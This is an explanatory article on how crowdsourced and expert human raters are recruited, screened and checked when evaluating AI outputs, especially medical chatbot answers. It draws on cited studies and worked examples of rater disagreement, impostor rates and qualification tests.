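# Crowdsourced raters in AI evaluation: screening for expertise, piloting and quality control

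## What crowdsourced raters do in AI evaluation

In crowdsourced evaluation, researchers measure how good or safe an AI system is by recruiting people over the internet to judge its outputs according to written instructions. These people are called raters, though some papers call them annotators, crowd workers or evaluators. Each thing they judge, such as a chatbot answer, is an item, and the group of people a study draws its raters from is its rater pool.

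In an invented example, a research team has 100 answers that a chatbot gave to patients' questions. Three online raters read each answer and mark it "safe" or "unsafe", where "safe" means that following the answer would not harm the patient. The majority mark decides the result for each answer, and the team wants to publish the percentage of safe answers. Real studies are much like this one. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in detail. Where the papers gave the figures, the median study had three raters and 170 rated samples.

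### Why people rate AI outputs

A multiple-choice test needs no raters because a program can compare each answer with the key, but free text, such as a chatbot's reply to a worried patient, has no key. Two good replies can share hardly a sentence, and a reply that matches a good one almost word for word can be dangerous because it leaves out a "not". Mei and colleagues found that about half of the papers at the conferences they studied in 2025 dealt with free text. Automatic measures work poorly on it, so researchers still treat human judgment as the gold standard, even though a shrinking share of these papers uses it.

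About half of the 284 papers used an LLM judge, a language model that rates the outputs of AI systems. Researchers still need people to check whether the judge is right. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared such judges with physicians on five medical tasks. No off-the-shelf model agreed with the physicians on all five as well as the physicians agreed with one another. Claude was the harshest judge on one set of published case discussions, with a mean score of 71% compared with the physicians' 88%, and the most lenient on a set of emergency-room cases.

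An LLM judge can also be reliable on one criterion and less reliable on another. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians and a panel of three LLM judges rated the same 95 simulated conversations between patients and chatbots. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the chatbot had given in to the patient. But the panel found that the chatbot had refused appropriately in 55.8% of the conversations, compared with 49.5% and 44.2% for the two physicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge against physicians on each criterion separately, because agreement about completeness may not carry over to safety.

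The human ratings used as a standard are themselves inconsistent. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) tested LLM judges on 52 cases from HealthBench, a public set of medical test conversations. On an agreement measure where 1 is perfect, the judges scored 0.667 to 0.674 against physicians, while the physicians scored only 0.728 against one another. Most of the judges' shortfall from perfect agreement was therefore also present among the physicians.

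### Where raters come from

The best-known open marketplace was Amazon Mechanical Turk. Kauffman (2026), who once worked there full-time, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that it opened in late 2005 and at one point had more than 500,000 workers signed up. It closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026). Anyone could post a task and set a price per piece. Workers were paid once the customer approved their work or the time for objecting ran out, and Amazon charged the customer a fee of 20%, or 40% for tasks with ten or more assignments. Customers could require qualifications, but they knew each worker only by an identification number. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that Leib Litman, a co-founder of the competing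 service CloudResearch, found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold these numbers.

A research panel keeps a standing list of members who have answered questions about themselves. On the panel Prolific, the researcher sets the pay, which must be at least $8 an hour; Prolific's *What is your pricing?* recommends at least $12. The company adds a fee of a third for universities and about 43% for businesses. Researchers see members' IDs rather than their names, and can filter members by several hundred characteristics, including the industry they work in. Most of these answers are self-reported, so a filter for healthcare workers finds people who say they work in healthcare. Prolific itself verifies age and current country of residence.

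AI companies also get ratings from contractors who work through data companies. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 such workers in the United States. Their median wage was $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time without work. How much a researcher can learn about these workers depends on what the data company passes on, and there may be several layers of contractors between the researcher and the workers.

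The fourth route is to approach specialists directly, for instance through a hospital or a professional society, and agree on a fee or ask them to volunteer. The researcher then knows their names and can look up their licenses. Panels have begun to sell something similar. Prolific offers a separate pool of what it calls domain experts, people with training or professional experience in the subject of the items. Its *Domain Experts* describes skills tests and checks of qualifications and work history, and *Specialist clinical judgment for healthcare AI evaluation* adds that the company looks clinicians up in official registers such as that of Britain's General Medical Council. These are a vendor's descriptions of its own product, but a qualification checked against a register is more reliable than one a member has only reported.

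Experts also cost more. Prolific's *Introducing Domain Experts* recommends paying healthcare professionals at least $100 an hour. If each rating takes two minutes, the 300 ratings in the hypothetical study take ten hours and cost $120 at the panel's recommended minimum or $1,000 at the clinicians' rate, before fees. The difference is manageable for 100 answers but not for 10,000. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reports interviews with ten researchers who had worked on rating projects. Seven said practical limits such as cost and time kept them from using experts regularly.

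### From the pool to a published claim

Researchers make a series of decisions to get from a pool of raters to a published percentage, and Harvey and colleagues found that many of these decisions never appear in the published study. Recruitment comes first, and pay affects who takes part. Prolific, citing research by Aksoy and Nevo, notes that the lowest wage people will accept is correlated with traits such as attention span. A badly paid study therefore draws on a narrower part of the pool.

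Screening, the decision about who may take part, fails when people give false answers. In *MTurk Misrepresentation*, 15% of 6,832 respondents said they had at least one of two health conditions that the researchers had made up.

The instructions then have to define "safe" clearly enough that raters interpret it the same way. For example, they have to cover whether an answer is safe if every sentence in it is true but it fails to mention that the symptoms call for an ambulance. Otherwise, each rater decides individually. The amount of text rated at once also matters. One researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues had studied gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. Her team switched from rating single sentences to rating longer exchanges because it expected the raters to agree more, but it could then no longer count how often a stereotype came up. In the chatbot study, a single mark for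 a whole answer can similarly hide one dangerous sentence among ten harmless ones.

A pilot, a small trial of the task, should reveal such faults, but not if the team runs it with its own colleagues, who already know what "safe" is supposed to mean.

Raters tire or hurry while rating. In the union's survey, 87% of the workers said they regularly got tasks they were not adequately trained for. Of those who worked to an estimated time per task, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work.

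Next, the team discards ratings it does not trust, and its exclusion rule can determine the study's main result. A rule that is too lax leaves bad ratings in, but a team can also exclude too much. Webb and Tangney (2022) accepted only 2.6% of their Mechanical Turk responses as valid and blamed bots for the rest. In *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, Cuskley and Sulik (2024) objected that this figure groups people who were ineligible and never took part with people who took part and failed a quality check.

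Aggregation combines several ratings of an item into one result, which hides how close the vote was. Suppose three raters judge each of 100 answers, and the majority rates 90 of them safe. The published figure is the same whether all 90 verdicts were unanimous or 30 of them were two to one.

Finally, the team draws a conclusion, which can easily go further than the ratings support. Even if every rating were correct and the 100 questions were a random sample of what patients ask, 90 safe answers would be compatible with a true rate of safe answers from about 83% to 94%. If the team picked the questions by hand, the percentage applies only to those questions. An answer could also be dangerous even though three raters saw no danger in it.

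### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory distinguishes reliability from validity. Reliability is whether repeating a measurement would give the same result. Validity is whether the ratings measure what the researchers say they measure. Suppose that one patient in the invented study takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks what would help against a headache. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen, at the usual dose and with food. All three raters are lay raters, meaning they have no training in the subject. They know ibuprofen from home, find the answer sensible and mark it "safe". Three new lay raters do the same a week later. The ratings are reliable but wrong, because ibuprofen taken with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding.

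Agreement between raters is therefore evidence only about reliability. Harvey and colleagues point out that raters can agree because they share a false assumption or because they all misread an unclear instruction. Agreement also does not show whether the same rater would give the same item the same mark a month later, which is another part of reliability. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported testing this.

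Reliability still matters, because ratings that change at random from week to week cannot be measuring harm. But it is easier to show than validity. To show validity, the team needs to compare the ratings with independent evidence, such as a pharmacist's review of a sample of the answers. It also needs to ask whether its definition of "safe" covers everything a reader would take the word to mean.

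Validity is also a property of a measure rather than a person, as Cuskley and Sulik stress. The lay raters who missed the bleeding risk may be excellent judges of whether a patient would understand the answer.

### Three causes of a wrong rating

Researchers cannot tell from a rating alone why it differs from the answer they expected. The rater may have been careless, skipping a line, working while tired or clicking through to get paid. Justin Sulik told the Association for Psychological Science that 5% to 10% of online data are likely to be junk, depending on the platform, and that long, dull and badly paid tasks make the problem worse. He also warned against reading too much into a single lapse, because people who are trying hard have lapses too.

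Another cause is missing knowledge, as in the warfarin case. Those raters read every word and followed the instructions, so a question that tests attention would not catch them. Adding more raters of the same kind would not help either. If each of three raters slips on one item in ten, independently of the others, the majority is wrong on only about 3% of items. But if nine in ten lay raters have never heard of the interaction between the two drugs, a majority of three will get that answer wrong about 97% of the time. A nurse among the three who marks the answer "unsafe" will then seem to be the inaccurate rater, because the other two disagree.

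Raters can also disagree because they hold legitimately different views. Suppose a chatbot tells the parent of a feverish but lively four-year-old to wait until morning before calling a doctor. Two experienced pediatricians may disagree because one accepts a small risk that the other does not. Researchers long treated all disagreement as noise to remove by aggregating ratings. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) recounts how this assumption came into doubt, partly through work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found that raters judging whether one sentence follows from another still disagreed however many ratings were collected.

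The raters for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic online comments, reviewed their disagreements and gave a reason for each. They had at first given identical answers for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected their errors, and with cases where they accepted both answers as right counted as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of the comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different but defensible readings. These proportions will not carry over to medicine, because toxicity leaves more room for opinion than drug interactions do, but the procedure of asking raters for their reasons before deciding who was wrong would. Methods that score raters by their closeness to the consensus skip this step, and *NUTMEG* (2025) warns that they can erase the valid views of a minority.

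Sometimes the task is at fault rather than the rater. Harvey and colleagues distinguish ambiguous tasks, where the instructions don't say enough to determine the rating, from impossible ones, where the item doesn't contain enough information. For example, a chatbot's answer about a dose may be impossible to rate if the rater isn't shown the patient's age or weight. They cite a 2025 study by Zhang and others of managers who responded to widespread disagreement of this sort by rejecting the work of large numbers of raters and refusing to pay them, which did not make the instructions any clearer.

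## How raters' knowledge and background change their ratings

A pharmacist would have caught the dangerous advice about ibuprofen and warfarin that three lay raters marked "safe". But experts aren't necessarily better at every rating task. When researchers have compared them with lay raters, the results have depended on what the raters had to judge and on what qualified the experts.

### What expertise consists of

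Subject knowledge means knowing the facts that a rating depends on, such as which painkillers are dangerous with warfarin. Professional experience means having dealt with such cases at work. Skill at the rating task means applying the study's instructions correctly and consistently from one answer to the next. Lived experience means having been in the situation, for instance as a patient who takes warfarin.

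A person can have one of these without the others. Someone who has taken warfarin for ten years may know from the leaflet to avoid ibuprofen but know nothing about other drugs. A doctor who went from medical school into hospital management has medical knowledge but little experience advising patients. An experienced surgeon can be a poor rater if she ignores the study's definition of "safe" and marks down every answer she would have worded differently. A psychiatrist who has written thousands of notes about patients may never have read one about himself.

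Even people with the same profession can rate very differently. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three physicians compared answers to 70 questions that hospital staff had sent to a drug information center in Germany. More than half of the questions involved drug interactions. For each question, the physicians saw one answer from the center and one from ChatGPT-3.5, without being told which was which. They agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.943, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less on whether an answer contained a factual error (0.486). The physician with one year of professional experience found errors in 45.7% of ChatGPT's answers, the one with four years in 32.9%, and the one with 23 years, a specialist in clinical pharmacology, in 55.7%.

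A study with only one of these physicians could therefore have reported 23 faulty answers or 39. The specialist probably knew more than the other two, but the study had no answer key, so it can't show whether he found more real errors or was just stricter. Specialists can also be more lenient than other clinicians. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, experts on inflammatory bowel disease rated answers about that disease 4.32 out of 5 on average, while other clinicians rated the same answers 3.95.

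In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), six clinician raters guessed whether a clinician or a chatbot had written each piece of advice about diabetes. When they committed to a guess, five of them were right 82% to 100% of the time, while the sixth was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The result shows that people with similar qualifications can differ widely in what they notice in a text, although guessing the author is a different task from judging safety.

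### Lay readers and medical advice

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether lay people notice bad medical advice. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". From these judgments, the researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low. They then ran three experiments with 100 online participants each. Every participant read ten answers, drawn at random from a pool of 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers.

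In the first experiment, participants guessed who had written each answer. They were right about half the time and about as confident when wrong as when right. In the second, they rated how trustworthy each answer was from 1 to 5 without knowing its source. The doctors' answers averaged 3.85, the inaccurate AI answers 4.06 and the accurate AI answers 4.26. Only the accurate AI answers were rated significantly higher than the doctors'. Participants called 87% of the inaccurate AI answers valid, compared with 81% of the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow the advice in either. In the third experiment, the researchers labelled the answers with a source, often a false one. Participants trusted accurate AI answers more when the label named a doctor, but the label did not increase their trust in inaccurate ones.

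The finding that lay people trust inaccurate AI advice as much as a doctor's needs qualification. An answer counted as low in accuracy if three physicians chose "maybe" and the fourth "yes", so the group could include answers that no physician had called wrong. The physicians also knew they were grading an AI. In a further test, physicians who did not know the source rated the AI's and the doctors' answers about equally, while physicians who knew it rated the AI's answers lower. Different physicians took part in the two conditions, so knowing the source may not explain the whole difference. But some of the gap between physicians and lay participants could come from the physicians' suspicion of AI. The doctors' answers were also hurried forum posts, some with spelling mistakes, and lay participants found them harder to understand than the AI's, so their trust may have depended on the quality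 of the writing.

This last possibility is a problem for the invented study of 100 chatbot answers, because chatbots write clearly whether or not they are right. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but lay raters still seem to see less difference between answers than physicians do. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 answer 30 questions from a medical forum on Reddit. Five physicians rated the three models clearly differently, with ChatGPT rated the most accurate and the least likely to cause harm. Ten lay raters gave all three similarly good ratings.

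However, the two groups answered different questions. The physicians rated accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, while the lay raters rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice. Three answers can be equally easy to understand and still differ in accuracy, so both groups may have been right. For ChatGPT, the answers that physicians found more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay raters to understand, which a team that asked only physicians would have missed.

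Lay raters are not always more trusting than experts. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients compared physicians' and a chatbot's answers to messages from people with cancer. When a message called for a medical decision, the panel rated the chatbot's answer slightly trustworthy or not trustworthy at all 49% of the time, compared with 7% for the physicians' answers. When a message only asked for information, the panel trusted both about equally. *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, a study of questions about inflammatory bowel disease, found a more familiar pattern, in which patients considered ChatGPT slightly more accurate than doctors and physicians thought the opposite. So a team can't correct for lay raters' errors afterwards by assuming they have a fixed size and direction.

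### Judging empathy

Whether a reply is empathetic is harder to settle than a factual question, such as whether two drugs interact, and it is less obvious who the expert is. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another responds. The conversations came in equal numbers from four datasets, each with its own rating questions, such as whether the reply showed an understanding of the other person's feelings. There were 21 questions in all. Three communication experts, all co-authors of the paper, answered the same questions that online raters had answered. The researchers then compared the median of the experts' ratings with the average of the crowd's.

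They measured agreement with weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and which penalizes large differences more than small ones. Between pairs of experts the median was 0.58. Between the crowd and the experts, kappa ran from 0.1 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33. (The paper is not quite consistent here. Its discussion gives the median as 0.20, and its detailed results include one value of 0.70, but the median of those results is indeed 0.33.)

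The crowd also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the reply to a person with a problem at work included "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everybody has. One crowd rater agreed, but another thought the reply validated the person's emotions, a third that it encouraged the person to say more, and a fourth that it showed understanding. Kumar and colleagues suspect that lay raters give credit for good intentions, whereas the experts rated the effect of the words.

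Training did not remove the difference. For one dataset, eight crowd raters had received up to an hour of training with feedback. When they rated whether a reply explored the other person's feelings, their agreement with the experts was 0.51, while the experts agreed with one another at 0.74 to 0.84. Averaging several crowd ratings did not close the gap either, but this was a weak test of averaging because many conversations had only one to four crowd ratings. The experts may also have agreed with one another more than experts usually do, since one of them had trained with another.

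The experts' ratings are the right standard for measuring empathy as communication scholars define it, but recipients' own ratings are a better standard for finding out whether they felt supported. In one of the four datasets, the people who had described their problems also rated how the reply made them feel. On six of the nine questions, the crowd's ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that this may be a coincidence, because both groups may rate generously out of politeness without perceiving the same things. That could explain why the crowd's ratings were closer, but it doesn't make the experts' ratings a good measure of how supported the recipients said they felt.

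### Three groups looking for bias

Raters can interpret the word "biased" in even more ways. In *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (2024), Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues wanted to know how often Med-PaLM 2, Google's language model for medical questions, gave answers biased with regard to race, gender, income or other parts of a patient's identity. They compiled EquityMedQA, seven sets of questions designed to provoke such answers, with 4,619 questions in total. Raters judged the model's answers to some of these questions and to some ordinary medical questions.

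Of the 282 raters, 11 were physicians and 9 were health equity experts, who work on unfair differences in health between groups. The other 262 were consumers from US survey panels, with no professional training in either field. The three groups gave 17,099 ratings in total. Their instructions listed six forms of bias, including giving information that is wrong for some groups, using stereotypes, accepting a prejudiced question without objection, and leaving out the social causes of a difference in health.

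All three groups rated answers to the same 240 questions, of which 140 were ordinary and 100 provocative. The physicians reported bias in 7.8% of their ratings and the equity experts in 22.0%, almost three times as often. On the EquityMedQA questions, however, the two groups barely differed, at 14.1% for the physicians and 12.6% for the equity experts. On a set of commonly searched questions, the physicians reported more bias than the equity experts, whose rate was 3.0%, so neither group was consistently stricter.

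Pfohl and colleagues took the majority view of at least three raters per answer in each group. On this measure, the consumers reported more bias in the mixed set than either professional group did. Younger consumers reported more bias than older ones, and Black participants reported more than white participants. Men and women did not differ significantly.

The choice of raters also affected a comparison between models. Raters saw pairs of answers to the commonly searched questions, one by Med-PaLM 2 and one by its predecessor, Med-PaLM, and said which was more biased. The equity experts found the newer model less biased in 19.3% of cases and the older one in 2.0%. The physicians' figures were 2.9% and 1.1%, and they saw no difference in the other 96%. Both groups favoured the newer model, but a team that asked only physicians would have reported almost no improvement.

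Pfohl and colleagues offer some explanations for these differences. Physicians may look first for biological accounts of illness and equity experts for social ones, while consumers may judge by their own experience. Consumers may also report bias as a precaution when they don't know enough to judge. The study's data can't show which of these explanations are right, and the groups also differed in workload and pace. The median consumer spent 13 minutes on three answers. The median physician rated 344 items, and one rated 3,006. Physicians typically spent about one minute on each item. Someone working that fast, or rating that many items, may overlook things that a consumer reading three answers would notice.

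Readers also learn little about who the professionals were. The paper gives their countries (the United States, Britain and India), years in practice and fields of work. Other details of their identity and professional training were "unavailable for reporting" because of how the team recruited them. This is a serious gap because age and race made a difference among the consumers, and readers cannot check whether the physicians and equity experts also differed in age and race. Five of the nine equity experts also had medical training, so comparing them with the physicians does not separate people with medical knowledge from people without it.

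There were few professionals, and some rated far more than others. The confidence intervals for the mixed set are far apart (0.060 to 0.098 for physicians and 0.191 to 0.250 for equity experts), but they were calculated as if every rating were independent, so they don't show how much the result would change with nine other equity experts. If two or three unusually strict people did a large share of the ratings, they could account for much of the difference.

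For some answers, we can tell which group was right. The researchers included nine questions about false beliefs concerning race in medicine, and five physicians and five equity experts rated each answer. Med-PaLM 2 repeated the myth that Black and white patients have skin of different thickness, and only one physician and one equity expert reported bias. Most raters also accepted answers that recommended older formulas for kidney function, which adjust the result for the patient's race, over newer formulas that don't. Both groups mostly missed the problem in these answers, so a low rate of reported bias depends as much on the raters as on the model.

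Other answers may have no single right rating. Suppose a chatbot correctly explains that one group of patients dies more often of a certain cancer because doctors diagnose it later in that group. The chatbot does not mention that these patients have worse access to doctors. A physician may find the answer correct and complete, while an equity expert may find that it blames the patients. They can agree on every fact and still disagree about what a good answer has to include. Averaging their ratings would give a number that represents neither view, so it is better to report the two groups' ratings separately and say what each group was looking for.

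### Reading psychiatric notes

Professionals and patients can also bring different interests to the same sentence. In the United States, patients now have a legal right to see their medical notes immediately. For *The Point of View of a Sentiment*, Valentine, Lepow and colleagues (2024) took 39 sentences about patients from psychiatric notes at a New York hospital system. Ten physicians and ten people without medical training or clinical experience marked each sentence as negative, neutral or positive. By majority, the physicians considered 54% of the sentences neutral and the non-physicians 44%, a difference of four sentences. The two majorities agreed on 80% of the sentences.

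Medical training may explain the difference, because it teaches physicians to read words such as "compliant" as technical terms. But Valentine and colleagues gave the two groups different questions. They told the physicians to imagine having written the sentence and asked about their attitude towards the patient. They told the non-physicians to imagine being the patient and asked how the description made them feel. A physician who imagined being the patient might well have answered as the non-physicians did. The study therefore shows that writers and readers can see a note differently, but not that medical training is the cause.

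It also could not show how psychiatric patients read such notes. For privacy reasons, the researchers did not ask the raters about their mental health, and some of the physicians and non-physicians may have had a psychiatric diagnosis. Having no medical degree is a poor substitute for lived experience of psychiatric illness. The researchers call the missing information a large limitation, since they most needed that experience.

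### When several lay raters can replace an expert

The best-known evidence in favor of lay raters comes from *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* by Snow, O’Connor and colleagues (2008). They gave five language tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, collected ten ratings for each item, and compared the results with existing expert ratings. The experiment produced 21,690 ratings and cost $25.82.

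In one task, workers rated how strongly 100 newspaper headlines expressed anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. A single worker was usually a worse judge than a single expert, but the average of several workers' ratings, four on average, correlated with the experts' ratings as well as another expert's did. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven and surprise nine. For fear, even ten workers fell slightly short of one expert, with a correlation of 0.689 compared with 0.711.

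Workers also did well on the other tasks. When they judged whether one sentence followed from another, the majority answer from ten workers matched the expert answer in 89.7% of cases. Experts had agreed with one another in 91% to 96% of cases on parts of the same material. In another task, workers read passages containing the word "president" and decided whether it meant the head of a company, the president of the United States or the head of another country. The majority answer differed from the expert answer in only one of 177 passages. In that passage, the experts had wrongly labelled an Egyptian president as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers disagreed with them.

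These results show that non-experts can also produce good ratings. They also show that pooling ratings works only if the raters' mistakes are largely independent. If one worker misreads a headline and another types the wrong number, their errors are unrelated and tend to cancel out. But an error that all raters share stays in the average however many raters there are. This may be why Kumar and colleagues found that averaging did not bring the crowd close to the experts on empathy. If most lay raters are too generous by the experts' definition, their average will be too generous as well.

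Raters also need the relevant knowledge, because a majority vote helps only if more raters get the item right than wrong. Snow and colleagues therefore chose tasks they expected to be "natural and learnable" for non-experts. Anyone who reads English well knows what a president is and can tell a sad headline from a happy one. The experts brought practice and care to these tasks, but they knew hardly any relevant facts that the workers didn't.

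The warfarin question meets neither condition. Too few lay raters know about the danger, and the others' mistakes are not independent, because they all lack the same fact and read the same confident, well-written answer.

If one lay person in ten knows of the danger and ten of them rate the answer, the most likely result is nine votes for "safe" and one for "unsafe". Snow's workers corrected the experts about the Egyptian president by the same margin. A team therefore can't tell from the size of the majority whether the majority is right. It has to know beforehand whether ordinary people can be expected to have the knowledge the item requires.

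Sometimes the team can supply the knowledge that raters lack. If a pharmacist lists the drugs that each patient in the study must avoid, lay raters can check whether the chatbot recommended one of them. This is a reading task, and several lay raters together should do it well. The list won't help with dangers that the pharmacist did not think of, such as a wrong dose or a missed emergency. Someone with clinical knowledge has to read the answers to find those, and one such reader seems too few, given that Krichevsky's three physicians disagreed.

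## Screening for expertise: stated background, credentials and tests

If the team with the 100 chatbot answers wants clinicians to read them, it has to decide whom to accept as a clinician, usually without meeting the raters. It can take a rater's word for it, rely on the profile the rater once filled in for the panel, check a license or set a test.

### Four grounds for admitting a rater

To screen by self-reported background, the team asks a question such as "Do you work as a doctor, nurse or pharmacist?" and admits everyone who answers yes. This takes a few seconds per person, but it doesn't verify the answer. Some people lie to get paid work, and honest people may interpret questions about their background broadly. For example, a hospital receptionist works in healthcare, and someone who left nursing school after a year may feel she has a medical background.

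A platform's occupation filter uses self-reported answers from members' profiles. Members often gave these answers long before the study existed, so they couldn't have tailored them to it. The filter also saves the team from screening thousands of people itself. But members may claim an occupation because they have learned that it brings more or better-paid work, and profiles go out of date. The categories may also be too broad, since "healthcare" can include both receptionists and cardiologists.

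A verified credential is a qualification that someone has checked against a document or register. American clinicians have a number in the National Provider Identifier (NPI) register, and British doctors appear in the register of the General Medical Council. A match proves only that someone of that name is registered. Anyone can search both registers and copy a name and number, so the team also has to check that the rater is the person listed. A genuine license doesn't prove knowledge of the subject being rated, because the same register can include both dermatologists and specialists in blood clotting. Verification takes time and requires raters to give up their anonymity, and qualified people expect more pay. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more on platforms that supply credentialed professionals to AI companies. Many relevant backgrounds, such as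 medical writing or living with an illness, have no license to check.

Teams can also pay a panel provider to verify credentials. *How verified doctors are bringing expert judgment to the heart of healthcare* (Denison, 2026), an article on Prolific's website, reports that the company's pool has more than 20,000 healthcare professionals with checked credentials. According to the article, professionals join by invitation only, and fewer than one in seven applicants reach the credential check. It also describes an eight-month project in which 20 clinicians made 465 approved submissions and had none rejected, which could reflect excellent work or lenient review. The article is a vendor's advertisement, and it doesn't report how many impostors the checks caught or missed.

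The fourth ground is a qualification test, a scored test that resembles the task. It comes closest to measuring what the team cares about, which is whether a candidate can tell a safe answer from an unsafe one. Preparing the test takes a lot of work, because someone with the right knowledge has to choose the test answers and decide which are safe. The team should also pay candidates for their time. Candidates can pass without the required knowledge by sharing solutions, retaking the test repeatedly or asking a chatbot. A test also covers only the knowledge it samples, so a rater who knows about ibuprofen and warfarin may know nothing about doses for children.

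### Why most self-declared clinicians can be impostors

Suppose the team's pool has 10,000 members, of whom 200 (2%) are clinicians. All 200 say so when asked, and 294 (3%) of the 9,800 others falsely say the same. Of the 494 people who say they are clinicians, only 200, or about 40%, are telling the truth. False claims outnumber true ones, even though only 3% of non-clinicians make them, because the pool has 49 non-clinicians for every clinician.

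If *p* is the share of clinicians in the pool and *f* is the share of non-clinicians who claim to be clinicians, the share of self-declared clinicians who are real is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Now the team adds a test that 90% of clinicians and 10% of impostors pass. This leaves 180 clinicians and about 29 impostors, so about 86% of the remaining raters are clinicians. The test multiplies the odds that a rater is a clinician by nine, the ratio of the two pass rates. If the team assigns three raters to each answer at random, impostors will be the majority on about 64% of answers without the test and about 5% with it.

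The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In every row of this table, the test passes 90% of real clinicians, and the first row is the example above.

| Clinicians in the pool | Others who claim to be clinicians | Impostors who pass the test | Real clinicians among those who claim it | Real clinicians among those who also pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% | 86% |
| 2% | 1% | 10% | 67% | 95% |
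| 2% | 10% | 10% | 17% | 65% |
| 10% | 3% | 10% | 79% | 97% |
| 0.5% | 3% | 10% | 14% | 60% |
| 2% | 3% | 50% | 40% | 55% |

A team looking for a narrower profession, such as pharmacists, is closer to the 0.5% row, where even a good test leaves four impostors in every ten raters. If the answers leak and half the impostors pass, the test helps little. The calculation also assumes that clinicians and impostors sign up equally quickly. If impostors spend more time looking for studies, they may fill the places first.

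### How often people make false claims

Most prescreening responses can be honest even when most study participants are impostors, as the subtitle of Chandler and Paolacci's *Lie for a Dime* (2017) points out. In four studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, they found that a substantial number of people misrepresented characteristics such as their demographics or the products they owned in order to qualify. Some participants could read the criterion in the study's description. Others worked it out after being excluded on an earlier attempt, or from knowing similar studies.

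Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie* reports a University of Pennsylvania study in which 10% to 23% of participants in a paid survey about flu vaccination misled the researchers about their eligibility. Even small payments led people to do this.

Wessling, Huber and Netzer report that Netzer invited Mechanical Turk workers who had written more than ten Yelp reviews to take part in a study. Almost 900 began it, and all but 33 dropped out when he asked for a screenshot as proof. Some of them may have been honest people who found the request intrusive or too much trouble, so the number of liars is uncertain. Across several studies by the same researchers, 24% to 83% of respondents were probable impostors, depending on the study, according to the summary in *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers*.

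The problem also occurs outside Mechanical Turk. For *Fraud in Online Surveys*, Bell and Gift (2022) hired a well-known market research firm to survey current and former members of the US Army. They asked a question about saluting that any soldier should be able to answer, and then asked for details such as rank, deployments and type of unit. They judged 81.8% of the respondents invalid. Of all respondents, 43.3% failed the saluting question, 35.5% passed it but described careers that federal law or Army rules make impossible, and 3.0% passed it but described careers that were possible but very improbable.

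Bell and Gift had no service records to compare these answers with, and they call the fraud presumptive. The share of panel members who lie could also be well below four in five. If 7% of the panel had served, roughly the share of Americans who are or have been in the military, and all of them took part, false claims by about a third of the others could produce that figure. The true share could be lower still, because Army veterans are only part of that 7% and because some people seem to have taken the survey repeatedly. The researchers found at least 73 suspicious repetitions of unusual answers, which came in six waves over three days.

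The most recent count of potentially fraudulent entries comes from *Enhancing Data Integrity in Online Health Surveys Through Multilayered Security Measures* (Mora Pinzon, Fernandez de Cordova and Lor, 2026), which reports on a survey of American clinicians who had treated patients with limited English. The researchers advertised through professional organizations' newsletters and websites and through social media, and paid a $15 gift card. They classed 5,846 of the 5,886 entries as potentially fraudulent and verified the other 40.

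Their software rejected 2,895 entries outright, for instance because they came from outside the United States. The researchers reviewed the other 2,991 by hand. The signs were ambiguous for 767 of these, and the checks included looking up the supposed clinician in the NPI register or with a state licensing board. About three-quarters of all entries had arrived in regular waves, which suggests automation. Mora Pinzon and colleagues couldn't tell how many of their verdicts were right, and they may have rejected some real clinicians. The rate also comes from an open link that any person or program could follow. A closed panel that has already checked its members' identities should do much better, though commercial panels can also do badly, as in the Army survey.

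### Hiding the answer that qualifies

The team should ask about background before it reveals which answer qualifies, because people can only fake the right background if they know what it is. For the chatbot study, it could post a short paid survey called "Work and daily routines" that asks each person to choose an occupation from a long list. Everyone completes the survey and gets the same pay. A few days later, the team opens the rating task only to those who chose a clinical profession.

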